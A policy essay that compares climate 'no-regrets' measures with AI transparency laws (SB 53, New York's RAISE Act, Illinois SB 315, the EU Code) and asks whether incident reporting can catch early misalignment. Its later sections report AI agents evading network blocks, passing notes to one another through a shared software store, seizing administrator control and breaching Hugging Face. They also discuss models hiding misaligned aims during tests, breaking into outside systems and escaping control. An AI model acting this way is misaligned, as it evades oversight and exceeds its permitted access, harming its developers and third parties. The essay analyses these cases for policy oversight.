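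Heltberg, Siegel and Jorgensen (2009) defined no-regrets measures as those that bring net social benefits under all future climate scenarios, which is closer to the definition used in AI policy. In its 2012 report on extreme events, the IPCC preferred the more cautious term "low-regrets", and its examples included early warning systems, better sanitation and building codes.

### Energy savings that did not arrive

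The 1995 summary reported agreement that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10–30% beyond existing trends, over two to three decades, at no net cost or even at a profit. Yet many people don't install insulation even when it appears to save more than it costs, a puzzle economists call the energy-efficiency gap.

The usual explanation for why people miss out on no-regret savings is that markets fail. Homeowners may not know what they could save or may be unable to borrow the money, and a landlord has little reason to insulate a flat when the tenant pays for the heating. The IPCC accepted that no-regret savings exist only if such failures are substantial, and that governments can achieve them only if they can fix the failures cheaply. Another explanation is that the real savings are smaller than engineers predict.

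*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested this with a randomised study of the US Weatherization Assistance Program, which gives low-income households free insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. The programme had served more than 7 million households since 1976. It paid only for improvements whose predicted energy savings at least covered their cost, so by its own predictions everything it funded was no-regret.

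The researchers couldn't refuse anyone a place in a federal programme, so they randomised encouragement to apply. They randomly chose a quarter of about 34,000 Michigan households that were probably eligible and urged them to apply. They made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and gave a good deal of help with paperwork. The other households could still apply on their own. About 6% of the encouraged group ended up with weatherised homes, against about 1% of the rest. Because the encouragement was random, any difference in energy use should come from those extra weatherised homes. Dividing that difference by the difference in participation gives the effect of weatherising one home.

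Energy use fell by about 20% in these homes, which saved about $233 a year, compared with the $653 that the programme's software had predicted. The work cost roughly $4,600 per home, and the central estimate of the savings over its 16-year life was about $2,350. Even under Fowlie and colleagues' most generous assumptions, the savings covered only 76% of the cost.

The shortfall in savings does not appear to come from families using the better insulation to keep their homes warmer, which would have been a benefit too. Surveyors who visited homes on cold days found no significant difference in indoor temperature. Fowlie and colleagues think the most likely cause is the software, which overestimated how much gas the homes were burning before the work began.

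The estimated return to society, including the value of lower carbon emissions, was −7.8% a year. The IPCC's test for "no regrets" excludes that climate benefit, so the programme failed an easier test than the IPCC's. Each ton of carbon dioxide avoided cost about $200, when the US government estimated the damage from a ton at about $38.

These figures come from low-income homes in one state during a rush of stimulus spending, so they don't show that energy efficiency is a poor investment in general. But Fowlie and colleagues cite a Wisconsin study of better-off households that found a similar shortfall. In its own evaluation, the US Department of Energy estimated that a typical retrofit brought nearly $5,000 in benefits from fewer deaths, which would be enough to make the retrofits worth their cost. Fowlie and colleagues reject that figure because it rests largely on a survey question about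 whether anyone had needed medical attention when the home was too cold or too hot. The programme also helped poor families with their bills, which is a good reason to have it, but not the reason assessed in its cost test.

The campaign to persuade people to accept the free improvements also cost more than $1,000 for each home it got weatherised, which the returns above don't include. The IPCC (2007) had warned that estimates of such savings should count the cost of putting a measure into practice.

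Some no-regret measures fail for political reasons instead. The IPCC's 1995 summary cites studies in which phasing out fuel subsidies would cut global emissions by 4–18% and raise real incomes. Governments often keep the subsidies anyway because the people who receive them would lose out, and a minister who proposes ending them may suffer politically even if the country as a whole benefits.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh

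Adaptation provides a much more encouraging example. In November 1970 a cyclone killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The government and the Red Crescent then built a warning programme in which local volunteers spread the alarm by radio, flag and megaphone. Another severe cyclone still killed about 138,000 people in 1991. Many people ignored the warnings or had nowhere to go, since the coast had only a few hundred shelters.

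Bangladesh built many more shelters after that, and a lot of them serve as schools for the rest of the year. Cyclone Sidr in 2007 had winds at least as strong as those of the 1970 storm, and it hit when the country had about twice as many people. It killed roughly 3,400 to 4,200 people. When Cyclone Amphan came in 2020, officials evacuated some 2.4 million people, and fewer than 30 died in Bangladesh.

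Deaths fell by about 99% between two storms of similar strength, which is far too much to put down to luck, and warnings and shelters are the most obvious cause. Other differences could explain part of the fall. The sea rose much higher in 1970 than in 2007, a mangrove forest absorbed part of Sidr's force, and Amphan made landfall in India. Roads, phones and incomes also improved over those fifty years. Warnings and shelters easily meet the IPCC's definition of no-regret policy, because cyclones would hit Bangladesh whether or not the climate changed.

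The 1991 storm is the more useful example for policymakers. Twenty years of investment in warnings had not prevented a catastrophe, because too few people could act on the warnings they heard.

### Most adaptation has been small

Bangladesh's record is unusual. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2022) found that most adaptation so far was fragmented, small in scale and incremental, with more planning than implementation. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, the UN Environment Programme's 2025 review found that 172 of 197 countries had an adaptation plan, strategy or policy, but that 36 countries' plans were out of date. The same review found that few countries track what their measures achieve, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

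The clearest shortfall is in funding. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) summarises the UN programme's latest Adaptation Gap Report, which estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) gives $420 billion, apparently the same need with inflation added. International public funding was about $30 billion in 2024. Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple it, but even the tripled amount would cover at most 29% of the need.

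Many of the unfunded measures would be worth their cost in any climate. The World Health Organization, for example, says six measures, including heatwave warnings and more resilient water supplies, could save 1.6 million lives a year. Calling a measure no-regret evidently isn't enough to get it funded, and in this case the governments with most of the money are not the ones whose citizens would benefit.

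### Coping with today's weather

Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015), in *The dynamics of vulnerability*, challenge the idea behind much no-regret adaptation, that people who learn to handle today's weather will be better prepared for tomorrow's climate. They argue that coping with ordinary variation may not be enough for larger changes and can sometimes leave people more vulnerable. For example, a flood wall keeps out ordinary floods, so people build behind it, and a flood that overtops it then does more damage than it would have done before the wall was built.

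Water conservation saves a dry city money and water in any climate, which makes it look like a no-regret measure, but it can also make a severe drought harder to manage. Households that have already fixed their leaks and given up their lawns have little left to cut, a problem water managers call "demand hardening". Selling less water can also unbalance a utility's budget. *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation* (Dilling, Daly and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with US city water systems about their responses to drought. Of 19 cities, 15 encouraged conservation outside droughts too, and 10 mentioned reduced flexibility as a drawback of their drought measures. Dilling and colleagues concluded that well-resourced cities should stop talking about "no regrets" and start discussing tradeoffs.

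A related criticism is that low-regret measures stop short of the large changes that severe warming would require. *Rethinking adaptation for a 4°C world* (Stafford Smith, Horrocks and colleagues, 2011) argues that preparing for four degrees of warming takes more than extending the measures that work for two. Raising a sea wall a little is worthwhile in most futures, but if the sea will eventually submerge the town, each improvement encourages people to stay.

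Defenders of no-regret adaptation have some good replies. Many poor countries are badly protected even against the weather they already have, which specialists call an adaptation deficit. The *Research handbook on climate governance* (2015) describes the argument that it makes no sense to pay only for the part of a sea wall that climate change makes necessary. On this view, development is the best preparation. Dilling and colleagues aimed their advice about tradeoffs mainly at richer places, and even the cities they interviewed were generally satisfied with conservation. Hallegatte's list of recommendations also already addresses some of the criticism, because it includes reversible choices alongside no-regret ones.

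Conservation and flood walls may still be good policy, but the criticism shows that a measure can help in most futures and still make the worst one worse. Someone who checks only whether each measure helps today will miss this.

### Stepping stone or substitute

Supporters of no-regret measures usually present them as a first step. The IPCC's 1995 summary argued that their benefits would offset part of the cost of a fuller climate policy and leave more time to learn. It also argued that the risk of serious damage gave governments reason to go beyond no-regret measures.

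In the United States, the Bush administration did not go much further. *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that critics wanted specific commitments on energy conservation and carbon dioxide from Bush's February 1990 speech on global warming and didn't get them. The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, had reportedly ordered changes to tone down the speech's concern about warming. According to All Our Yesterdays, the administration later threatened to stay away from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio if the new climate treaty set targets and timetables for cutting emissions. The treaty that emerged demanded very little. It had no binding targets, and the Senate approved it 92 to 0, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

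So "no regrets" worked in practice as a limit on what the administration would accept. It is less clear whether the idea caused the weak policy. E&E News' *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* notes that the same administration acted strongly on acid rain, so it was willing to burden industry when it accepted that a threat was real. It might have done even less about the climate without a cheap option. One administration's record can't settle the question, and experiments on whether mild policies weaken support for strong ones test it more directly.

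Some of the most effective climate policies did not qualify as no-regret. In the 2000s Germany paid far above the market price for solar power, which made little sense if the climate benefit is ignored. Yet its subsidies helped create the mass market that made solar panels cheap worldwide. A government that took only no-regret measures would not have paid those subsidies. Bangladesh is a better example of a modest start leading to stronger measures, although its government expanded its cyclone shelters only after another 138,000 people had died.

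### What carries over to AI

The IPCC's test, what a measure would be worth if the danger never arrived, is easy to apply to AI. IFP's cost criterion is much the same. Hiring government technical staff to test dangerous models might pass, since they could also help the government buy software sensibly. But advocates of most AI proposals claim something different, that a measure helps under every threat model, and every threat model assumes that some catastrophe is possible. A reporting law could help against all four threats and still not repay its cost if none of them is real, so someone who doubts that any of them is real has no reason to call it no-regret.

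Climate measures also had side benefits that people could measure, such as lower gas use from insulation and cleaner local air. Even so, the weatherisation programme ran for decades before a large randomised study found that its software had predicted about three times the actual energy savings. AI policy has no comparable way to check its benefits, because nobody can count the disasters that a transparency law prevented. Its supporters rely on expert judgement, as the programme relied on software, and they will find it harder to discover that they were wrong. They could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand what a policy should visibly change, such as how quickly officials learn of a serious incident, and then checking whether it changed.

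Disagreements about AI also differ from those about climate change. People dispute how bad warming will be, but scientists understand well how carbon dioxide causes it and have decades of atmospheric data. People still disagree about what would cause the harm from AI, so one camp's precaution, such as export controls, can look to another like part of the danger, which seldom happens with climate measures such as cyclone shelters.

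Bangladesh also had time to learn from its failures. It built a warning system after one disaster, learned from a second what was missing, and had another sixteen years to add shelters before Cyclone Sidr. New AI models arrive every few months, and the worst accidents may leave no chance to try again. A government that sets up AI reporting now and plans to work out later who can act on the reports is roughly where Bangladesh was in 1991, with a warning system but too few shelters.

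## What do transparency laws reveal about each threat?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to make AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU has a code of practice with much the same purpose. All of them make companies tell outsiders something about their models, but mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and said it uses transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

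### What each law requires

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, these large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

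The framework is a standing document in which the company describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its own framework and must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material change. It also publishes a transparency report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

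New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, though Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that a few important differences remain. The main difference is the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, so it could ask for more without a new law.

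Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly independent audit of whether the company complies with its framework. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework, along with a report on each model, and sends these to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator. The company has to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

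| | Applies from | Published to everyone | Sent to an agency | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Framework; report on each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Framework; report on each new model | Company disclosures; incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Framework; report on each new model; some audit results | Incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |
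| EU Code, under the AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Summaries where needed | Full framework and model reports; incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only one of the three state laws, California's, is in force. Most evidence about how disclosure works comes from what companies have published, either under that law or voluntarily.

### Publishing to everyone, reporting to an agency

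Publishing and reporting, the two columns of that table, serve different purposes, though both are often called "transparency". A published framework lets customers, journalists, researchers, investors and the company's own staff compare what the company promised with what it does, without having to trust a regulator. But attackers and rivals can read it too, which gives the company a good reason to leave out the most informative parts. SB 53 allows the company to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

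A confidential report can contain much more than a public one. A company might tell an agency exactly which test its model failed, when publishing that detail would show a terrorist which weakness to exploit. But the public then depends on the agency to understand the report and act on it, and cannot check whether it did. In California, these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

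An agency also learns only what companies think they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear.

The choice between confidential reporting and publication matters to people worried about concentrated power, because confidential reporting gives a government knowledge about the most powerful AI systems that its citizens don't have. If the government is the danger, publication is much better.

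### Misuse

The laws fit the threat of biological and chemical weapons best. Developers can test whether a model helps people make such weapons, for example by comparing how far novices get with and without it. They can set a threshold at which the help becomes dangerous and say which safeguards apply above it. Developers can easily include all of this in a framework, and outsiders can at least ask whether the threshold is sensible.

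Transparency laws cover cyberattacks less well. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital network in which a criminal gang closely directs the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even though it is clearly misuse. The EU Code avoids this gap by listing offensive cyber capabilities as a risk whether or not a human directs the model.

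Disclosure has already shown that a safeguard on paper may not be working. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary written for cybersecurity specialists, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anyone relying on Anthropic's earlier account of its safeguards would have been too confident for most of a year. Anthropic deserves credit for finding and publishing the problem itself, but this also means that nobody outside the company had been in a position to find it.

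Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company saw concerning results in trials of how much its models assist with biological tasks, and that it blocked what may have been attempts to use the models for bioweapons. Such information is useful to other developers and to biosecurity officials, whatever they think about the risk of rogue AI.

However, the laws reveal nothing about safeguards outside AI developers, such as whether a DNA supplier screens its orders or a hospital patches its software. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing them in frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to manage these risks alone. That seems right for misuse in particular, because an attacker needs more than a model to carry out an attack.

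### Misalignment

Misalignment is harder to disclose than a dangerous capability because the developer may not know about it. A company can measure fairly directly whether its model can explain how to culture a virus. It is harder to measure whether the model has aims that it conceals during tests, so the company's best evidence may be an argument instead of a test result.

Transparency reports can also come too late. SB 53 requires one when a company releases a new model, but a misaligned model could do harm inside the company months earlier, as OpenAI's unreleased models did in July. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their published frameworks must also explain how they manage that risk, including the risk that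 a model gets around their oversight. Illinois has a similar requirement for frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Anthropic's August report goes well beyond these minimums. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that the company used internally and had not released, and sets out its case on misalignment as a chain of claims that a critic can attack one by one. In simplified form, the argument is that:

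- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide;
- the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm;
- severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely;
- misalignment that appears only in some contexts would probably do little harm, and safeguards would probably stop it from causing a catastrophe.

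The argument depends heavily on the third claim, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the claim is false. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

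METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

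A "low" risk is much less reassuring when it depends on a model's limited capability than when it depends on good safeguards. Good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but each better model reduces the safety margin that limited capability provides, and nobody can be sure that the next risk report will show when that margin has gone.

The review also allows a rare comparison between what a company publishes and what it knows. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main protections against a misaligned model. One comparison cannot show that redactions generally make a company look better, but companies choose what to redact, so outsiders should probably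 not assume that the omissions are neutral.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were checking the company's reasoning using its own account of the facts. They also called their review relatively lightweight. The terms of the review let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through a series of lapses that Anthropic described, including unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources and a production training run in which the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. A company that publishes its mistakes can look more dangerous than a rival that made the same mistakes and kept quiet, which gives companies a reason to disclose less.

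### Race concerns

People who worry that competition makes companies careless want disclosure to show which ones are cutting corners. Frameworks partly do this by making it obvious when a company lowers its standards. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, complained that the third version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

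Publishing the policy let critics and rivals see the change but did not prevent it. A company that sees its most safety-minded competitor drop a promise to stop has less reason to make that promise itself. Amodei believes in the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which one responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for the rest. Both effects are plausible, and published frameworks make both possible.

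Companies are often least willing to publish the evidence that would be most useful for judging a race. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

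That fear is reasonable, and someone who worries about racing should share it. If a company has found a way to make AI do research twice as fast, publishing the details could help everyone else do the same. Publishing only the fact of the speedup has risks too, because rivals would learn that they are behind, but no one would learn whether the leader is being careful.

Redaction can also hide a company's uncertainty. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement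 was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound further from doubling its pace, and more certain that it had not, than it was.

The difference matters because companies use such thresholds to decide when to take more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

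People whose main fear is a hostile state have the least to gain from these laws. A Chinese laboratory that does no business in California has no duty to publish anything there, but its researchers can read what American companies publish. The harm is probably small, because the frameworks contain little of technical value. Requiring companies to explain publicly how AI speeds up research could give away more, so confidential reporting is clearly safer for people with this concern.

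### Power concentration

The laws are least useful to people who fear that a small group will use AI to take control. SB 53's list of catastrophes includes a model that escapes the control of its developer or user, but not a developer or user who has full control and abuses it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. The law protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, so an engineer who discovered that executives had made a model secretly loyal to them might struggle to qualify for that protection.

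One useful kind of information is who can use the strongest models. SB 53 ties its public reports to release, so a company that keeps its best model for itself doesn't have to publish a report on it. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its most capable model in July was an internal one, which it called Model 2 and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anyone who worries that a company's internal models will get far ahead of those the public can use would want to know the size of that gap every few months, for every leading developer.

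The EU Code is better at revealing how companies intend their models to behave, including whose instructions the models should put first. A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. An official could in theory check whether a model is supposed to obey its maker over the law. But the report is confidential and describes only what the company says it intends, so a company training a secret loyalty into its model would be very unlikely to disclose it there.

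The last threat comes from what governments do with the models and to the companies that make them. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter placing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using the models. A single official had changed who could use two of the world's most capable models, and none of the transparency laws gives the public a right to see such an order. States have little power to make the federal government disclose such things, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

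Better-designed laws could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to publish the behaviour they train for and the time between first internal use and release. This would cost companies little and give this camp a more direct reason to support transparency. Most of the benefit it gets now is indirect. Requirements on frameworks and incidents make companies somewhat less opaque in general, and a group planning to seize power would presumably prefer a company that publishes nothing.

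### How disclosure could reduce risk

Information makes people safer only if someone acts on it, and the most direct way to do so is to enforce companies' own commitments. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked only embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer violates its published framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

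An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied any breach, saying it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but accepted that the text was ambiguous. The law improved matters by giving outsiders a specific promise to argue about, although OpenAI had written that promise and was also interpreting it.

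Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, one with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to internal risks, but the description need not commit it to much. Lawyers would advise any company to keep its commitments weak, so vague frameworks are likely to become the norm unless a regulator can reject them. The fines are unlikely to change this, because a $1 million penalty is trivial beside Anthropic's deals for computing power, which Calvin puts at $500 billion.

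Outside scrutiny has a better record so far, mostly where companies allowed it voluntarily. In May METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing for scrutiny can also help. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after staff began assembling material for METR, they found transcripts the search had missed, and then a fourth case.

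Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. No state law required them to take part. A company can decline next time if it dislikes the results, and companies with more to hide have more reason to decline.

Regulators might also learn enough from disclosure to act well later, which Winter and Bullock see as the main benefit of reporting rules. New York's regulator could do this because it can make new rules based on what it learns. SB 53 does not let California's Office of Emergency Services order a company to fix or withdraw a model, however alarming a report is. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that government must always keep the authority to act when private checks fail.

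### A first step or a formality

The case for starting with transparency is that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) recommended transparency backed by outside verification, and cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what can happen when companies know more about the dangers of their products than anyone else does. SB 53, which is less strict than SB 1047, followed much of this advice. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it.

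Critics reply that the laws mostly codify what the leading companies already did, and they are largely right. These companies already had voluntary frameworks and published long "system cards" with their models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a company in Illinois can meet some of the basic reporting duties by putting the information in its system card. The Illinois law encourages disclosures that match the industry's best practices but doesn't require them. The most revealing documents of 2026, Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews of it, went far beyond the legal minimum. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says governments and companies developed the wider consensus on frontier AI rules together, which helps explain why the laws fit existing practice so well.

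Codifying a practice still has some value, because companies can abandon voluntary practices when they become inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally the same year SB 53 came into force, but it cannot legally stop publishing a framework. Legislators could raise the legal minimum by requiring specific thresholds, independent access to redacted material and regular reports on internal models. The first two would mainly help people worried about misuse and misalignment, while the third would also help those who fear a company quietly pulling ahead of everyone else.

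## Can incident reporting catch early signs of misalignment?

Incident reporting covers what actually goes wrong, including dangers that a company's safety framework didn't anticipate. The findings in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe timely reports as essential for keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Such warnings would be especially valuable for misalignment, because a developer may not know that its model has a harmful tendency until the model acts on it, but signs of misalignment are also unusually easy to miss.

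### How a warning gets lost

For incident reporting to work, someone at the company must detect the incident, and the company must decide that the law covers it and send a report. An agency must then work out the cause and pass the lesson on to other companies whose models might do the same thing. A warning can be lost at any step. If half of the remaining warnings are lost at each of the first three steps, only one in eight reaches the agency.

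Misuse often has a victim who notices it. When a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital finds its computers locked and calls the police, whether or not the AI company wants the publicity. But when misuse has no victim yet, such as an attempt to design a biological weapon, the developer may be the only one who sees it.

Early signs of misalignment usually look more like that second case. Suppose an agent cannot reach a file it needs and tries to get round the block on its internet access. The attempt may go unnoticed in the logs. An engineer who finds it may reasonably treat it as a software fault and close the hole. If someone suspects a deeper problem, the company's lawyers may tell them there is nothing to report because nobody was hurt.

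### What the law counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, sets out:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
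- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three categories require actual harm, although under the second, a billion dollars of property damage would count even if no one was hurt. If someone copied the weights of the world's best model but had not yet used them, the theft would not trigger a report. Late in the bill's passage, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, to meet opponents' objections.

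Only the fourth category can catch an early warning, and it requires the developer to judge that the behaviour was deceptive, that no test was designed to produce it, and that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that understands its model poorly could decide in good faith that any of these conditions was not met. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger.

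The EU's AI Act has a different problem, which is that its definition of a "serious incident" is hard to apply to a model that misbehaves during a test inside the company that made it. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system* that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A system is roughly the finished product, such as software that screens job applicants, and a model is the component inside it. The Code of Practice helps by telling companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. LawAI suggests that the remaining uncertainty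 may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, takes California's four categories and removes most of the harm requirements. Unauthorised access to model weights and "loss of control of such model" would both count without any resulting injury. The deception category is almost unchanged, and the remaining one still requires harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident from when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of delay.

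| Event | SB 53 (in force) | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or injury | If it is a serious security breach | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | If it leads to a listed harm or a serious security breach | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer | If it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | If it leads to a listed harm or a serious security breach | If it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
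| Usual deadline | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |

The bill does not define loss of control, so the term could cover any agent that gets out of its test environment, or only one that its developer cannot stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that could help. It separates deviation, which does little damage and is easy to interrupt, from "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can be stopped, and "strict" loss of control, which is severe and very hard to stop. Congress could require a report for each level, with shorter deadlines for the worse ones.

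### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

The July breach is the best test of these definitions because OpenAI later published a detailed timeline. OpenAI's technical report shows that the warnings began two months before the breach.

On May 8 an agent in training tried and failed to get around the block on its internet access while working on a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. Within a week other agents were leaving each other notes in a shared software store, asking for files. By May 26 some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

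A second alert came on July 5. This time investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI shut it down, restricted access, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents began using another route out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

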